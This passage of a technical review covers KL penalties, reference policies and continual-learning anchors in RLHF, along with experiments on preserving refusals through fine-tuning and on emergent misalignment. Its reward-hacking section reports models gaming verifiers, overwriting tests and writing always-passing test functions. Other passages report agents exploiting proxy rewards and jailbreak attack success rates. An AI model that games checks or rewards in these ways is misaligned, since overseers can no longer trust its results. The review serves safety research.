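The weight α on the original policy limits the total drift. Let d be the logarithm of the factor by which the odds between two responses have changed since the start, and let Δ be the difference in their rewards. Each fully optimised round changes d to (1 − α)d + Δ/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If α = 0, d grows by Δ/β every round without limit. If α > 0, d converges to Δ/(αβ), the value a fixed reference would give with a penalty of strength αβ.

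With β = 1 and α = 0.1, ten rounds raise the probability of the response that began at 0.001 to 0.40. With more rounds, it converges to 0.957. Giving the original policy a small share therefore bounds the drift, but only as tightly as a fixed penalty ten times weaker would.

To train toward this optimum, He and colleagues sample responses from the current policy and imitate each one with a weight of

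(π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α × exp(A/β),

capped at about 20. Responses that have become much more common than they were originally count for less, and those with high rewards count for more.

They trained a model with 7 billion weights on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its answers with those of the starting model. The new method won 92.4% of comparisons on average, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarisation, where the rates were 98.3% and 83.0%. On harmlessness the rates were 85.8% and 85.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

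When α was 0, with no pull toward the original, the model exploited the reward by writing needlessly long answers, 8% of which had no proper ending. This is direct evidence that anchoring only to the current policy is not enough. He and colleagues also report higher reward than other methods at a given KL, but they measure their own method's KL partly from the current policy, so the comparison does not show that the model stayed closer to its original behaviour.

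### Online EWC and decaying importance

Weight anchors face the same choice. If each new task adds its Fisher values to the penalty, the springs grow stiffer until the network can hardly learn. Online EWC, which Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, credit to Schwarz and colleagues, prevents this by letting old importance decay:

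1. Finish task n and make the resulting weights the new anchor.
2. Compute the task's Fisher values, F_n.
3. Set each weight's importance to Ω_n = γΩ_{n−1} + F_n, where γ is between 0 and 1.
4. Train on the next task with a penalty proportional to γΩ_n.

This is Huszár's single penalty when γ = 1. If γ = 0.9 and every task has the same Fisher values, the total importance never exceeds ten times that of one task, so the network can always keep learning.

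The drawback is that the oldest learning loses its protection. Suppose safety training gives a weight an importance of 9 and an anchor at 0, and every later task pulls it toward 1 with a stiffness of 1 and adds an importance of 1. After ten tasks, the weight is at 0.53 with no decay (γ = 1) and at 0.67 with γ = 0.9. After thirty, it is at 0.77 or 0.96. Even without decay, the weight keeps moving as more tasks pull on it, because their combined importance eventually outweighs that of the safety training. Developers who want one disposition to outlast the others could exempt its Fisher values from the decay and keep its anchor fixed.

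### Anchors on several timescales

A single running average has one memory span, set by c. The neuroscientists Benna and Fusi proposed a model of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, that remembers over many spans at once. It represents the synapse as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the working strength of the connection, and learning adds liquid to it or takes some out. For a beaker in the middle of the row,

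C_k du_k/dt = g_{k−1}(u_{k−1} − u_k) + g_k(u_{k+1} − u_k),

where u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is its area and g_k is the width of the tube to the next beaker. Liquid flows toward the lower level. Deeper beakers are larger and have narrower tubes, so they respond more slowly.

Two connected beakers, with areas of 1 and 100, both start at level 0. Adding one unit of liquid to the first raises its level to 1, but once the levels even out, both stand at 0.0099. If learning adds a unit a hundred times, both end at 0.99. The larger beaker is an anchor that resists a brief push and gradually yields to a sustained one. For learned values, this makes the model attractive but is also its weakness, since a flawed reward can persist for as long as a good one.

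According to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, a memory in simple two-state synapses fades exponentially, and its lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. In the beaker model, the memory fades as 1/√t, so after a delay 100 times as long, a tenth of the signal remains. In earlier models where memories faded as 1/t, only a hundredth would remain. These results assume that memories are unrelated and that increases and decreases in synaptic strength balance. Neither assumption holds in general for a trained network.

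Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the beakers with whole policies. The first policy acts and learns from reward, and seven hidden policies follow it in a chain. KL penalties pull each policy toward its neighbours, so the pull depends on differences in behaviour rather than in weights. A further penalty limits how fast each policy changes, and its strength rises fourfold at each step along the chain, from 0.5 to 8,192.

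They tested the chain on simulated bodies that switched between two tasks every million steps, without telling the agent when the task changed. On a pair of humanoid tasks, none of the ordinary PPO agents learned both, while the chained agent kept improving on each. In a sumo-wrestling game, agents trained against their own latest versions. The final chained agent beat nearly all its earlier versions, while PPO agents with weak or adaptive KL penalties lost to many of theirs. PPO agents with stronger penalties forgot little but were weaker than the chained agents throughout. The advantage over the adaptive penalty was small, and each setting had only three runs.

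Shortening the longest timescale did much more harm than using fewer policies to cover the same range. The chained agents tended to start slowly, probably because every hidden policy began as a copy of the untrained one. The same arrangement would keep a chatbot close to whatever policy its developers used to initialize the chain.

The hidden policies were not usable as backups. When the task changed, they all quickly got worse at the old one, and the acting policy outperformed them at almost every point. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that this happened because the penalties match single actions rather than whole sequences of behaviour. Developers who may want to restore an earlier disposition would still have to save a separate copy of the model.

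Chua and colleagues applied the beaker model to successor features, which are predictions of how often an agent will encounter features of its surroundings. Multiplying these predictions by reward weights gives the value of an action. The agents moved through slippery rooms or controlled simulated bodies whose mass gradually drifted. Methods that protected old learning did better than methods that reset part of the network to keep it adaptable, and the beaker model did better than online EWC. Six or nine hidden levels worked better than three. But under mild drift, consolidating ordinary value estimates worked better than consolidating successor features.

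Their anchor covers the agent's predictions and leaves the reward weights free, so the experiments are about preserving knowledge of the world while goals can change. The method also requires plain gradient descent, because adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's updates and disrupt the timescales. This is an obstacle for language models, which developers usually train with adaptive optimizers.

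## When a flawed reward overcomes the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty partly because a reward model's scores are most reliable for text like the reference policy's. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to the reference that it cannot exploit the reward model's errors, but this can fail in several ways, even with a fixed reference.

### Over-optimisation curves

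Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the quality that designers care about falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully in language models. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which the training never used.

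The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the curve was R = d(a − bd).

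The first curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1. Over-optimisation has brought the gold score back to its starting value by ln d = a/b, where d is 2.72 times its value at the peak and the divergence is 7.4 times its value there.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, limiting only how far training moved along the gold-score curve. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, a developer has to know roughly where the gold score peaks to choose a good β, and finding that peak requires the true reward.

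A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward.

The true score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data, and keep rewarding length when answers become absurdly long. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the true score still rises half as much as the proxy.

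Collecting new human judgements on the current policy's responses should therefore help. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times during training would add b·d·ln k to the final gold score, assuming that a and b stay constant and distances add up across rounds. Resetting the reference policy, as in the previous section, provides no new judgements but may still help a little. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

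Later papers have largely confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model judge supplied the reward, and a stronger model checked the results. Policies trained with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 exploited the judge in much the same way as policies trained with no penalty.

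Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of drift depends on the number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

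where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, a budget above 7.1 nats is of no further use with 600 comparisons, and the figure for 300,000 comparisons is 13.3 nats. Five hundred times as much data does not even double the drift that it can support.

They tested the predicted dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although ln M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so they leave out errors that arise during training.

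### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A KL penalty charges little for making a very rare response somewhat less rare. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response one time in a million, and an error in the reward model gives that response a reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% costs

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

and adds about 100 to the mean reward. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty is only 82, so the change still pays. The policy can leave the other 99% of its responses as they were, and both its average divergence and a small sample of its output would look normal.

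In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved when this can happen without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. The results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

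The table shows the KL penalty for making a response with reward t common enough to add 10 to the mean reward. The response's original probability is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed column and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed column.

| Reward of the response, t | New probability | Cost, heavy-tailed (nats) | Cost, light-tailed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
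| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

Theorem 1 generalises the heavy-tailed column. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. Theorem 2 covers light-tailed rewards, for which a limit on the divergence also limits the mean reward. The gain in mean reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For example, if the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.082 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.41.

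Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. It requires that each token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as is usual in RLHF. A policy then exists with an enormous proxy reward and almost no divergence from the reference. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility V is light-tailed, that policy is no more useful than the reference, because by Theorem 2 a tiny divergence can barely change the average of V. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

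The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalizing constant Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy, which is then infinite for every β. No policy is optimal at any penalty strength, because another policy always scores higher on the penalized objective.

Theorem 4 gives the conditions under which the penalty works. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit. Theorems 5 and 6 give similar results for a different kind of optimisation, which accepts any response with a proxy reward above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, nearly every accepted response scores highly because of a huge error, and the average utility of accepted responses returns to that of an ordinary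 response. If the error is light-tailed enough, their average utility rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 chatbot responses. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the mean reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore appeared light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a later reward model could behave differently.

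Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe. Gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues even though reward models seem to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on true quality. In one of their examples, true quality V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for middling responses (V between −1 and 1) and absent for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of these responses approaches 0 in the limit, although it works out to 1. With either value, average quality eventually stops rising as the score increases.

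The theorems also prove only that bad policies with high scores exist. Training still has to find them, and it can reinforce a one-in-a-million response only after sampling it. This protects current systems to some degree, but only as long as training searches inefficiently.

### When the anchor is only an imitation

The reference policy may be a poor copy of the behaviour that developers trust. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, so a KL penalty toward it keeps the policy close to those predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this is a much weaker safeguard than a penalty that keeps the policy close to how people actually behave.

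Part of the problem is that KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitation is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes takes the harmful action and the person never does.

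Training an imitation on more data makes such errors rarer in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal learner must remain uncertain about what the trusted person would do in new ones. Their learner considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Any program that predicts the person well can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to maximising reward once event E has happened. The two programs make identical predictions until E first happens, so no data from before then can be evidence against the altered one.

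If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the original's weight. An agent that waits for E and then maximises reward incurs a total KL penalty of at most 20 × ln 2, about 14 nats, over the rest of its existence. Longer training helps only by leaving fewer simple events that could serve as E, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

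This learner is an idealisation that no computer could run, and the proof also requires an agent capable enough to find the reward-maximising strategy. The accompanying experiment tests a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning can push a model that imitates people into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small KL penalty.

The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, played the student. The agent earned a reward for the positive sentiment of each student reply. Mixtral also served as the reference policy, and the agent was designed so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

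With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence was a reliable source of reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. Agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the untrained model's better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%.

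If a policy always does something that people do less than once in 22,026 conversations, its KL divergence from human behaviour is more than 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. They concede that their proof also requires the best-rewarded behaviour to be generally simple, which the experiment does not show.

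In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence, whereas the recent controller described earlier limits the divergence per token.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a "pessimistic" imitator as the reference instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If one model puts two actions at 90% and 10% and another puts them at 60% and 40%, the imitator gives them 60% and 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks a person for help. As long as the set contains a correct model, the imitator never overstates the probability of an action, so a penalty toward it is at least as strict as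 one toward the trusted person and still rules out any action that the person would never take.

The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. Requests provably become rare over time, but in an unfamiliar situation the models may disagree about everything. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent can surpass it.

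### Stricter penalties and bounded rewards

Bounding the reward is the simplest repair. If no response can receive more than some maximum reward R, the infinite rewards in the heavy-tail theorems cannot occur. But under a KL penalty, the odds between two responses can still change by a factor of up to exp(R/β). A bound can also introduce an error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards removes its incentive to limit the size of extreme losses.

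Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the exponential factor with a roughly linear one by adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

½ Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]².

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared divergence is about 50, compared with a KL divergence of 0.082. Combining the two penalties at equal strength limits the factor by which the optimal policy can raise a response's probability to about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. For the earlier response with a reference probability of 0.001, the optimal probability at β = 0.1 is 0.9% under the combined penalty, compared with 95.7% under the KL penalty alone.

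The change to DPO takes one line of code, which replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref). Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the preference data cover adequately, and that DPO has no such guarantee. The proof assumes bounded rewards, human choices that follow the standard model of preference, and a network that can represent the optimal policy. Like any anchor, the penalty also holds back rare responses that really are better.

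When an agent takes many steps, a penalty on changes in its action distribution can miss the harm altogether. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient and is rewarded for saving money on it. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's distribution of situations and actions and the original policy's.

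Their theorem starts from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under the original policy. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, true reward must improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best penalty strength of each kind. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

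| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

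The KL penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations it left the policy about where it started. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, a penalty on situations is the same as one on responses, so the last row compares only chi-squared with KL. The difference there is within the spread between runs. The method's advantage is for agents, and using it requires a second network to estimate the divergence, which can make errors. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which developers normally do not have.

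### Reward hacking in reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models with a program that checks each answer, and such programs are proxies too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that exploit a checker's assumptions about what counts as correct, producing answers that pass without the intended reasoning. Models trained on coding tasks have also overwritten tests or ended programs early to pass.

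A KL penalty strong enough to suppress this behaviour can also keep the model from learning much of the task. In one coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to define its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, 49.8% of its responses under one system prompt combined such a function with a wrong solution. A strong enough KL penalty reduced the cheating, but accuracy then stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method, PPR, suppressed the cheating under every system prompt tested and kept the accuracy gain from training.

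Other recent methods constrain the direction of weight updates or favor flatter solutions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to drift in the main direction of the weight updates. Keeping updates aligned with directions from a trusted run delayed the hacking substantially. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes steering training toward flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the objective and the reward tends to be more accurate. This method did better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one on mathematics in which it stopped the model from exploiting a language-model judge.

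## Experiments on keeping safety training through later fine-tuning

Most of the retention experiments so far measured skills, such as recognising digits or answering chemistry questions. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether anchors also preserve a disposition, usually the refusal of harmful requests. Most of them consider a fine-tuning service, where a company trains a model to be safe and then fine-tunes it on data uploaded by a customer. The company controls the training method but not the data, which may contain harmful examples.

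The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful response. A second language model usually judges the responses. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since many of the prompts are plain requests, not attempts to trick the model.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 66.0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 6.2% after fine-tuning to label film reviews as positive or negative. Since both datasets were harmless, something other than harmful content caused the difference.

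Ordinary forgetting is part of the explanation, because nothing in the loss on mathematics problems protects refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that do the most damage to safety. They computed the size of the gradient for each of 15,000 harmless instructions, which measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients or 3,000 chosen at random. The attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with large gradients, 5.8% with medium gradients and 12.7% with random examples. LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same order.

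The large gradients came mostly from the format of the examples. Answers in these examples averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the group with mid-sized gradients, and many came from classification or short factual questions. A safety-trained chatbot tends to give long answers, so a one-word target requires a large change even when the content is harmless. Training on these examples also left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training. Bach and colleagues suggest that the large gradients partly reverse the earlier safety training, but the correlations they found between gradient size and that direction of change were modest (0.18 to 0.41).

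### What each method holds in place

The experiments compare the KL penalty and EWC with several other continual learning methods. The methods differ in what they constrain and in which inputs they use to measure change.

| Method | What it holds in place | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Output probabilities | Usually the new training data |
| EWC | Weights that mattered to earlier training | Old examples, used once to compute importance |
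| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | The network's final internal state | The new training data |
| LDIFS | Internal states at several layers | The new training data |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Raw output scores | Stored harmful prompts |
| A-GEM | The loss on old examples | Stored safety examples |

LwF originally matched the old model's outputs, but Alssum and colleagues used a version that matches the old model's final hidden state instead. LDIFS does something similar at about every fifth layer.

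Before fine-tuning, Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores a few hundred harmful prompts, the safe model's refusals, and the raw scores (logits) the model gives every possible token at each position in those refusals. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the squared difference between the stored scores and the current ones. Identical scores give identical probabilities, so DER works much like a KL penalty on harmful prompts.

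A-GEM edits the gradient instead of penalizing changes to the model. It computes one gradient for the new task and another for a sample of stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the two conflict, and A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the task gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (1, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), their dot product is −1, so A-GEM changes the task gradient to (1, 0). A small step in that direction has almost no effect on the loss for the sampled safety examples.

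### Refusals after training on a customer's data

Alssum and colleagues used safety examples that were half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. The later tasks were mathematics, film reviews and Python programming, with 5,000 to 10,000 examples each. The methods that replay safety data stored 5% as many examples as there were in the task data. The table gives the ASR on each task, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, with the task score in brackets.

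| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% (22.0) | 0.2% (87.3) | 0.0% (20.1) |
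| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8) | 2.2% (90.4) | 9.3% (14.6) |

Refresh Learning replays stored examples, with a short unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges the weights after training. For each weight, it keeps either the change from safety training or the change from task training, whichever is larger.

EWC was too weak on mathematics, where the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful prompts, and too strong on programming, where the score fell by more than half. The comparison includes only one EWC result per task, so it does not show whether a different λ would have balanced safety and task performance better. The three methods that replayed safety examples kept the ASR below 2% on every task, and DER and A-GEM did so with little loss in task performance.

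Harmful examples in the customer's data make safety training harder to keep, because they directly contradict it. When 10% of the examples were harmful, plain fine-tuning gave an ASR of 77% to 87%. A-GEM's ASR rose to 16.6% on mathematics and 15.0% on film reviews, while DER's stayed below 6% on all three tasks. The next table shows the ASR for mathematics as the harmful share increases. Lisa, an existing defence, alternates between training on safety data and task data, and penalizes large weight changes.

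| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

LwF's collapse between 10% and 20% harmful data is hard to explain. Alssum and colleagues suggest that matching an old model is difficult when the new data differs greatly from that model's training data. But LwF averages both its task loss and its penalty over the customer's data, so a larger harmful share gives harmful examples more weight in both.

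The 10% figure is also doubtful. In the paper's main results, LwF has the same ASR on the three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%) with clean data as with 10% harmful data. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of values may be a copying error, and LwF may have started to fail well before the share of harmful data reached 20%.

DER's main drawback was over-refusal. When 10% of the data was harmful, its models refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 1% to 3% for LwF. DER stored only harmful prompts, so its penalty did nothing to keep the model answering harmless ones. DER may also have preserved over-refusal that the safe model already had before fine-tuning, since the comparison leaves that model out.

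Replay needed little data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's ASR on mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also gave a better balance than LwF on two other models. Its ASR was 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, compared with 12.5% and 11.1% for LwF.

### Anchoring without safety examples

Developers may not have the original safety data, especially if another company trained the model. Bach and colleagues therefore tested methods that do not need new safety examples for each task. They fine-tuned each of three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the ASR averaged over the four stages and three runs.

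| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Fifth with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference. EWC did better than the KL penalty on all three models, though it helped substantially only on Qwen2.5, so penalties on outputs are not always the safer choice. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made LLaMA-3.1 less safe, but the model's average ASR was lower with EWC (40.2%) than with plain fine-tuning (44.2%). On HarmBench, a more varied set of harmful prompts, the ASR was higher with EWC (31.0% against 27.8%).

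O-LoRA confines each new task to directions at right angles to those used for earlier tasks. The best method trains only on examples with middling gradients and uses no anchor. In the spring example, this weakens the pull of the new training instead of stiffening the spring that opposes it. Some of the benefit comes from using fewer examples, because training on a random fifth of them also helped. Limiting the size of large gradients while keeping all the examples helped much less, giving an ASR of 31.2% on Qwen2.5. Selecting the examples adds 51% to the computation. The rates varied so much between stages that small differences in the table mean little.

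EWC's mixed record may be due to protecting weights one by one. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won et al., 2026) argues that this protection is incomplete because safety depends on combinations of many weights. Suppose refusals depend only on the sum of two weights. Freezing the first does not protect them, because the second can still change the sum. If the network's two parameters are instead the sum and the difference of those weights, freezing the sum protects refusals completely and leaves the difference free for the new task.

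To find such combinations in a real network, Kim and colleagues run harmful prompts through each layer and record the patterns of activity. They rewrite the layer's weights in terms of the main patterns, measure which of the new coordinates matter most to refusals, and freeze those. In a test on LLaMA 2, plain fine-tuning gave an average ASR of 53.8% over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights reduced it to 34.0%, freezing half of them reduced it to 18.4%, and freezing 10% of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7%.

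Changing coordinates helped less in another of their tests, which started from the chat version of LLaMA 2. Freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates lowered the ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%, and changing coordinates lowered it further to 6.9%. Kim and colleagues did not test EWC, which penalizes changes to weights instead of freezing them, but its diagonal Fisher matrix has the same limitation.

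### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Beyond eroding refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad harmful behaviour, called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to a question about everyday life.

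Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared ways to prevent this during training in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples of each. GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

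They also asked questions from the same field as the training data. By their standard, a good method should let the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data but keep it from spreading. Few developers want a model that gives bad medical advice, but the test shows whether a method blocks only the unwanted generalization or blocks learning altogether. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on the medical data.

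| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| LDIFS, strength 1.0 | 20.21% | 51.27% |
| Selected safety data, 5% added | 1.48% | 52.35% |

At a strength of 0.1, the KL penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by about 90% or more in all four fields. A penalty strong enough to eliminate the misalignment also removed most of what the model learned from the data. LDIFS had almost no effect, and its results barely changed over a hundredfold range of strengths, so its penalty may have been too weak throughout. LwF, which like LDIFS matches internal states on the new data, worked well on clean data for Alssum and colleagues.

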